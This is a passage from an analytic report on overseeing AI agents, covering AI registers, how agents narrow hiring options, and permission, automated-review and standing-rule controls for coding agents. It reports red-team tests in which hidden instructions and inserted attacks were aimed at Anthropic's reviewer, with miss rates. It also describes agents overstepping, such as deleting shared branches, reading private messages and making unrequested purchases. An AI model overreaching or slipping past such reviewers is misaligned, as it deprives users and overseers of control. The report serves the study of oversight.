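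The entries also omit much of what an affected person would want to know. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe what the software does and its expected efficiency gains, but obscure the discretion and training of the people who use it. Nearly a quarter don't specify their data practices. The entry for a system that verifies identity documents says it works "when certain criteria are met", which doesn't help someone whose passport it rejected. The researchers studied the entries rather than how the offices work, so some departments may oversee their systems better than the register suggests.

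In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests adding links to the impact assessments, only some of which are public, and recording whether and at what point a human oversees the system. The links would be the most useful addition for checking compliance, provided each entry also stated whether the directive applies. Anyone could then list the systems that lack a required assessment. Scassa also points out that the government will have to work out how to record agents. An agent that several offices use for different tasks may need an entry for each task, because its name alone reveals little about what it decides. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

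### Registers elsewhere, and the right to an explanation

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common template for describing their tools. It has fields for human review and appeals, and adding both would improve the Canadian register. In the US, Executive Order 13960 requires federal agencies to inventory their AI uses, but each agency keeps its own inventory, which makes comparisons harder. Scassa notes that the Dutch register covers municipalities as well as national bodies and includes 13 entries on policing, an area that governments might prefer to keep hidden.

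Agencies with a duty to publish don't always do it properly. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian federal agencies failing to meet their AI transparency obligations.

Even a complete register shows a refused applicant only that a system exists, not whether it played a part in their case. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties cover private lenders and employers too, whereas Canada's directive binds only federal institutions.

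A bank can't explain an agent's role in refusing an application unless it recorded that role. It could describe in general terms how the agent assesses applications, but an applicant whose income figure was outdated needs to know which figure the agent used. The bank therefore has to record the evidence the agent used when the decision is made, before it knows who will appeal.

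## How influence moves to whoever prepares the options

The person who approves an agent's recommendation usually doesn't see the options that the agent discarded, and a log can omit them even when it lists all the evidence behind the recommendation. As a company executive argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a recruiter who approves an AI-generated shortlist keeps the authority to choose but has less control over how the choice was formed.

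### One hire, from 200 applications to a signature

Suppose the manufacturer needs a maintenance engineer and 200 people apply. An agent prepares a shortlist of five, and the plant manager approves it.

| Step | What the agent does | What the manager never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the evidence | Reads the CVs but not the cover letters | A letter explaining that an applicant spent a two-year gap caring for a parent |
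| Drops options | Removes 160 applicants, most of them for lacking five years' continuous experience | Who the 160 were, and how many missed the cutoff by a month |
| Ranks the rest | Scores 40 applicants by their similarity to past hires | That the fifth and sixth scores were almost equal |
| Sets the default | Ticks the top five for interview and asks for a written reason to add anyone else | How the list would look in a different order |
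| Writes the summary | Describes each of the five in three lines | That the applicant who "changed jobs three times" worked for two firms that closed |

The manager may spend an hour on the five summaries and reject two of them, but she has applied her judgement to only 2.5% of the applicants. If the best engineer is among the 160, reading the five summaries carefully won't help her find that person. The later steps are easier to undo, since she can scroll down to the sixth name or open the original CV if she has time.

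The agent may be allowed only to recommend, and each step may look reasonable, because someone has to reduce 200 applications to a manageable number. Human recruiters also narrow the pool, but different recruiters tend to make different mistakes, whereas an agent can apply the same bad cutoff to every vacancy.

### Why the approver goes along

An approver who knows less than the agent has good reason to accept its proposals, as the finance officer did with her clerks' suggestions in Aghion and Tirole's model. The model also puts a value on doing so. Let *B* be the superior's gain from her own favourite project, and let *α* be the share of that gain she gets from the subordinate's favourite. With *E* and *e* again the probabilities that she and the subordinate are informed, her expected gain before the cost of her own research is

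*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

For the finance officer *E* was 0.2, and for her clerks *e* was 0.9. If *B* is $100 and *α* is 0.8, she can expect $77.60 per decision, $57.60 of it from proposals she accepted without checking. The case for accepting unchecked proposals depends on strong assumptions. All projects look alike until someone investigates, and an investigation reveals either everything or nothing. At least one project is so bad that nobody would choose blindly, but the subordinate's favourite always leaves the superior better off than doing nothing. That last assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which can recommend something harmful by mistake. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case, in which one of the plausible projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can prove which one. She should then withhold approval until he has ruled it out.

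Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether a firm should give the final decision to an AI or to an employee. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and everyone knows how reliable it is. The employee has her own favourite, and the harder she works, the more likely she is to learn about the options. The firm assigns the decision, then the employee chooses how hard to work, and whoever doesn't decide reports to whoever does.

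If the AI decides, the employee's research matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she does less of it and may, in the paper's phrase, "fall asleep at the wheel". If she decides, her research also lets her choose her own favourite over the AI's. This raises her benefit from becoming informed from (1 − *E*)*b* to (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that the AI finds something, *b* is what her favourite is worth to her, and *β* is the share of *b* she gets from the firm's favourite.

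Suppose a bank's AI finds the best decision in 70% of cases. The loan officer's favourite is worth 90% as much to the bank as its own, and the bank's favourite is worth half as much to her as hers. With *b* = 0.8 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, the model gives these results:

| Who decides | How often the officer is informed | Average value to the bank (best possible = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, with the officer's advice | 24% | 76.5 |
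| The officer, with the AI's advice | 52% | 80.4 |
| The officer, without AI | 80% | 72.0 |

The AI finds the best decision more often than the officer does, but the bank gains by letting her decide because she then investigates more of the cases where the AI fails. If the AI found the best decision only 20% of the time, the value with the officer in charge would fall to 70.4, less than without any AI. Athey and colleagues also find conditions under which a firm would use a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the employee dislikes, to make the employee work harder.

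There is some evidence for the effect on effort. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of AI-assisted recruiting in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but, when given higher-quality AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

In the model, the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing, so it never recommends a wrong one. Real agents often do, which makes the officer's own research more valuable than it is in the model. The model also assumes that the person who holds the decision can choose freely. If the officer can pick only from the options an agent gives her, she has less reason to investigate, and the bank may accept the drawbacks of a human decision without getting the human effort that justified it.

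### Options that a model rarely recommends

An agent's recommendations can differ from what the company wants, even though the agent has no career to advance. One reason, which Park studied, is that vendors train values into their models. The *behavioural feasible set* is the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce in a given situation, however the customer words the prompt.

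In the formal version, *p*₀ is the probability that the model recommends its usual favourite of two options. The set contains every probability within a limit *κ* of *p*₀, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To make the model favour the other option, *κ* must be at least

−½ ln[4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)].

This is about 0.5 if the model recommends its favourite 90% of the time and 1.6 if it does so 99% of the time. Customers can't observe *κ*, so Park tested how easily models change their recommendations.

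The test used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Option A put profit or speed first, while option B followed values that vendors train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising. The company could keep producing and monitor the contamination (A) or stop and find the source (B). Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal means that a model favoured B without pressure but chose A more than half the time under pressure.

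| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so a company that changes vendors could get different advice.

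Park also had the two Llama versions rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The average weights for the groups were about as unequal as before, but they favoured different groups.

A low reversal rate may reflect good judgement as well as a hard limit, so it doesn't show that the models gave bad advice. Many companies would want an agent to recommend stopping a contaminated production line, and one sentence about bankruptcy is a weak reason to change that recommendation. The Llama comparison is the best evidence that training caused the change, though the training also taught the model to follow instructions. The commercial models were small, and vendors have since released much stronger ones. An approver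 still can't tell from a recommendation alone whether the other option lost on its merits or had almost no chance from the start.

### What professionals do with recommendations

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a lending game. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

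One group of professionals had no AI, another saw applicant grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points from a loan of 100, but would apparently have got 120 by always following it. These figures may overstate how well the AI performs, because Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues didn't evaluate the models on a separate test set, as they acknowledge in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

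The grades still changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and the group that used it favoured men, while Italians did worse than they had without AI. An AI can therefore shift outcomes even if people often reject its advice, and people may not notice the shift. The professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it, so asking approvers whether an agent influenced them is a poor check.

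An AI's suggestions may have more influence when candidates are otherwise equal. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices reflected the AI's racial bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no strong reason to reject the suggestions.

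The best contrary evidence comes from real admissions decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

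The officers in that study had two advantages that the plant manager lacks. They could read each application in full, and the university didn't use the score to eliminate anyone. The experiment also compared one score with another, so it can't show whether having any score changed the decisions. Still, it is good evidence that experts who can read the whole file don't automatically follow a score.

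Defaults have mixed effects. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Lee and colleagues cite another study of Kentucky's bail reform, which found that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that linked more frequent overrides by managers to worse hires. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight works.

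The research is also limited. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers and found only 14 with direct evidence on how workplaces allocate decision authority between people and AI. The hiring and admissions experiments above tested grades, scores and suggestions, but not an agent that removes most applicants before a person sees them.

### Giving the approver a view of her own

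The manager could record her choice before she sees the agent's. If she judges 100 applicants this way, disagrees with the agent about 20 and then switches to its view on 15, the company knows that the agent changed 15 decisions. It can later check whether those changes were improvements. The Joint Research Centre's experiment doesn't show whether this protects people's judgement, because all three groups stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before choosing. Recording a choice first won't help much if the manager bases it on the agent's summary. She has to read each file in full, so the company may want to do this only for a random selection of applicants.

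A more direct remedy is to show her a random sample of the 160 rejected applicants. If eight of the 160 were suitable, reading 20 files would give her about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one, and finding even one would be reason enough to question the cutoff. Software outside the agent's control should choose the sample and show her the original applications. According to Aghion and Tirole's footnote, the superior must be able to verify the evidence, and an agent's statement that someone was unsuitable doesn't meet that standard. I expect this remedy to catch the most errors for the least work, but it needs a trial.

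A second agent could argue for the applicants that the first one rejected. Park cites economic theory in which advocates present selective evidence but competition between them limits the damage. The theory is a reason to try a second agent, but it doesn't show that this works with AI. If both agents start from the same 40 applicants, neither will mention the other 160. More explanation may not be enough either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

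People can also set the criteria themselves. The manager would decide what counts as relevant experience, and whether gaps matter, before the agent reads any applications. She probably won't foresee every ambiguity, so the company should test her criteria on old applications to see whether they would have excluded any of its best engineers. Park advises against letting AI rank options at all in areas where tests show that it can recommend only a narrow range.

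Companies can test these remedies themselves. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests comparing people who work alone with people who see an AI's prediction, either by itself or with reasons linked to the evidence. A bank could add one group of officers who record their own view first and another who see a sample of rejected options. With 200 loan applications per officer each day, the bank could measure changes in decisions within weeks, but it would have to wait for repayments to learn which decisions were better. The manufacturer hires too few engineers to run such a test and would have to rely on others' results.

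## Human approval, automated review and standing rules compared

A plant manager who approves one shortlist a month has time to read 20 extra applications, but a programmer whose agent asks for permission every few minutes can't study each request so closely. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, ask so often that they have produced the best data so far on how to check an agent's actions in advance.

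Besides having a person approve each action, teams commonly use automated reviewers and standing rules. An automated reviewer is a model or program that checks a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. A standing rule specifies in advance whether all actions of one kind are allowed, forbidden or sent to a person.

### One command, three checks

Suppose a programmer at the manufacturer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, some stored on the programmer's own computer and others on a server that the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar case adapted from the company's incident log.

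Under per-action approval, the agent stops and shows the programmer the command. She has to work out from a line of code which branches it would delete, and recognize that they are on the server and that colleagues may still need them. If this is her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, she may see "delete", remember that she asked for a clean-up, and approve the command.

An automated reviewer receives the programmer's request and the agent's command to delete branches. It blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer. The reviewer tells the agent why, and the agent can then delete only the local branches or ask her what she meant.

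With a standing rule, the result depends on what someone wrote weeks earlier. A rule against deleting anything on the server blocks the command even when the user wants the deletion. A rule that allows all branch commands lets the deletion through without anyone checking it. If the rule is "ask", the user has to approve or reject the command herself.

Products usually combine human approval, automated review and standing rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, standing rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval apply before automated review, according to Anthropic's documentation.

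### What the reviewer blocks

Anthropic calls its automated review "auto mode". The reviewer doesn't check everything. Reading and searching files goes ahead without it, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the team can inspect those in the version history. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to websites. The default settings contain more than twenty blocking rules, which cover four kinds of action:

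- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs;
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from unknown sources or passwords it happened to find;
- skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work.

A fast filter first accepts or rejects each action. If it rejects one, a slower stage reasons about the same action and makes the final decision. Since an action goes ahead if either stage accepts it, the two are in parallel in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, and the error rates changed as their model predicts. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share allowed through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share for the two stages together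 could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where attackers may hide instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

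When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, control returns to the user, who approves actions by hand. If the agent is running unattended, the process stops instead.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the automated reviewer with people. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

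The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Having a person check every command the reviewer allowed would therefore have added very little protection, at least in this setting.

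Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to prompts after seeing many of them. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue also can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers missed about five in six even early on.

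There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and benefits if customers' agents work for longer without interruption. It also chose commands that were clearly dangerous, which suits a reviewer built around a list of dangerous actions. The testers had no stake in the code, so they risked nothing by approving a strange command in a disposable environment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 82% of the practitioners they surveyed were also more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment.

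The 13.6% therefore probably understates how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work. But they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the reviewer's 89%, and having a stake in the work is unlikely to make that much difference. The reviewer's rate may also be lower in less obvious cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed many actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

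### Evidence from real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands, and a reviewer who judged every prompt correctly might approve 99% of them. But when the agent describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, the same users reject 39% of its plans, so they are clearly able to refuse.

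Many users have switched off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have at some point either disabled the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic also found that nearly half of users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a given language to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Without an automated reviewer, these users would often have no review at all.

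Anthropic then compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model review sessions flagged by its safety systems and grade how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

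Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. The percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed this advice, the manual sessions included more of the work that could cause serious harm.

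Two outside firms attacked the reviewer on Anthropic's behalf. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts against any of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so most of the protection in that test came from the models' own resistance.

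Automated review appears safer than what most programmers do with permission prompts. The evidence doesn't show that it is safer than an expert who reads a few important requests carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, and since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code it has been the starting mode for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on).

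### Why people stop reading prompts

In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues published interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees' reasons were mostly practical. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another thought reading every request defeated the purpose of having a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some approved without much thought when they had a deadline. Others relied on a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer that limits what the agent can damage.

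People pay more attention when a request looks risky. About 77% of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. Extra care helps only if people can recognise a risky request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but gave little indication of what it would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs.

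Developers' care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent that copies a password or deletes a file may leave no trace in the code.

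Warnings may not help much either. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both awareness of problems and approval habits. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of seven types of action. This weakens the explanation that Anthropic's testers were careless only because nothing was at stake. Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, so neither gives reliable rates for programmers in general.

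A history of approvals is a poor guide to what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against products that learn from it, since a person who has approved the same kind of request 50 times may be tired or in a hurry. A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on another way and couldn't tell whether it was respecting the limit. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean "not that file" or "do nothing that needs my password", and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't let them specify which.

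### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

A standing rule could in theory avoid these problems, because the person decides once, without time pressure, and the decision covers all later cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. The excess actions, which Yan calls overreach, included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

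Each participant worked under one of three systems. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, used by 44 people, an automated reviewer allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

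| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

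The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but they were often more permissive when the assistant later asked. "Ask" rules produced 56 prompts for overreach actions that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these actions.

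It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Those who would have refused may have already chosen "never", so only the more willing people saw the prompts. That could explain at most part of the difference, because even counting everything the rules blocked, 60% of the overreach went through among people with rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. Yan didn't test this, though participants reported feeling highly in control under all three systems.

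The result for automated review may matter more to companies. The reviewer referred all 7 overreach actions to a person, but participants then approved 46% of those prompts. This reviewer could only allow an action or ask a person about it. Claude Code's reviewer can also block an action and leave the agent to find another way, which gives a distracted user fewer chances to approve something harmful.

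The experiment was short and involved no real money or data. Its definition of overreach was also strict, since it included calling the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of people in every group approved when asked. The pattern holds without that call: people approved 32% of the remaining overreach prompts under per-action approval, 40% under automated review and 61% under standing rules. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. In the original randomised sample, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was slightly larger than in the full sample, at 25 points, but only 16 people in it had standing rules.

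Narrower rules might work better, since a rule for all spending has to cover both the taxi that the user requested and the lounge pass that nobody wanted. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient only. The user would have to confirm the rule, which partly answers Salerno and colleagues' concern about learning from approvals that users give when tired.

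Yan's participants who had to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The people and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the prompts also differed. Yan's described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and nobody saw more than 18 of them. Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands, sometimes after dozens of earlier prompts. People may be much better reviewers when the requests are few and easy to understand.

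### What deserves a person's attention

A plan meets both conditions better than a command does. Each plan covers a whole task, so there are fewer to approve, and it describes the purpose and scope of the work in ordinary language. In the branches example, the agent could write that it intends to delete 14 branches on the shared server, including three that colleagues changed this month. The programmer could see at once that this is not what she wanted.

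People can also see in a plan the kinds of mistakes they already look for. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, 65% mentioned misunderstandings of the task, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond what they had requested. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Developers are reasonably well placed to judge whether an agent is solving the right problem, but an automated reviewer that sees only the developer's messages and the agent's commands may not be.

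The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch bad ones. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, and it is easy to say no before any work has begun. Nobody has yet repeated Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. People could also start approving plans out of habit if an agent produced 50 a day. If an agent leaves an option out of its plan, the approver won't see it, just as the recruitment agent's approver didn't see the 160 rejected applicants.

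An agent can also depart from a plan after someone approves it, so the individual steps still need checking. This is the best use of an automated reviewer, because it can examine the thousandth command as closely as the first. Long tasks may also need a few intermediate human approvals. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

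Another option is to let the agent finish and have a person approve all the changes together before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files and shows the user which files the agent added, changed or deleted. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. This approach doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately outside the files, such as sending a password to a stranger, so those must still be approved or banned beforehand.

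Several vendors vary how much they involve the user depending on the action. OpenAI's web agent Operator required confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a yes or no, or hand control to a person who changes the details before the action goes ahead. LangChain's developer tools let a reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. Editing is useful when, for example, a payment has one wrong figure, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject it may let it through to save time.

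Companies that use auto mode make similar distinctions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. At the self-driving technology company Nuro, engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright, and one of them personally reviews any comments that the agent writes on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped the automated reviewer from approving emails and chat messages to other people. These are customer stories published by Anthropic, so they don't show how often the arrangements fail, but they suggest that people want to keep control of messages to colleagues as well as technically dangerous commands.

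The manufacturer could divide its payments the same way. A standing rule would forbid the agent from changing a supplier's bank details. An automated reviewer would compare each payment with its order and receiving report, and block any that didn't match. The finance officer would approve a weekly payment plan listing the total, any new suppliers and any unusually large sums, and would decide the exceptions herself. If the rules and the reviewer settled 392 of the day's 400 payments, she could use her four hours to spend half an hour on each of the remaining eight, instead of 36 seconds on each of the 400.

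The reviewer's 89% came from dangerous computer commands and doesn't measure how well it would catch forged invoices. Before relying on a reviewer for payments, the manufacturer would have to test it on planted false invoices. It would also need to check some of the 392 afterwards, since no person would have looked at them individually before payment.

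## Checking, reversing and stopping after the action

Once 392 of the manufacturer's 400 daily payments go through without individual approval, the company depends on other controls. A *hard limit* caps what the agent can do, an *objection period* temporarily holds an action so that someone can block it, and a *reversal* undoes an action. In a *sampling audit*, someone examines a selected share of the agent's actions afterward. *Stop authority* is the power and technical means to halt an agent or a whole process immediately.

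| Control | What triggers it | Who acts | How fast | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | An action above a set amount or outside the permitted scope | The payment system | At once, before the action | Bad actions within the limit |
| Objection period | Every action of a chosen kind | Anyone who gets the notice and may block it | Before the period ends, say 24 hours | Faults that the recipients don't notice |
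| Reversal | Someone finds a fault | The agent's owner, often with a bank or supplier | Minutes for a database, perhaps weeks for a payment | Leaked secrets, money that a thief has moved on |
| Sampling audit | A schedule | An auditor | Days or weeks later | Most faults that happen only once |
| Stop | An alert or a person's decision | A monitoring program or an employee on call | Seconds to hours | Harm done before the halt |

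### Limits, delays and reversals

A limit on each payment does little to limit the total. An agent that may pay up to $10,000 at a time and makes 400 payments a day could pay out $4 million daily, so the company also needs caps on the daily total and on payments to any one supplier. These caps still limit only the quantities someone thought to track. OpenAI argues that when models work for hours, days or weeks, checking individual actions no longer shows where the whole sequence is heading. For example, a purchasing agent could place a year of small orders, each sensible on its own, and leave the manufacturer dependent on a single supplier.

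Limits also tend to loosen. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work. It also covers the need to justify adjustments in writing and to reverse temporary ones. If the manufacturer raises its agent's limit to $400,000 for one purchase, the payment system should automatically restore the old limit afterward.

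Unlike an approval step, an objection period lets a payment go ahead if nobody objects. This saves a lot of work if most payments are fine, and it lets the company consult people who would never be approvers. For example, the system could hold a payment for a day and notify the dock clerk who inspected the goods. But a 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening gives little protection, and a clerk who gets 50 notices a day will probably stop reading them.

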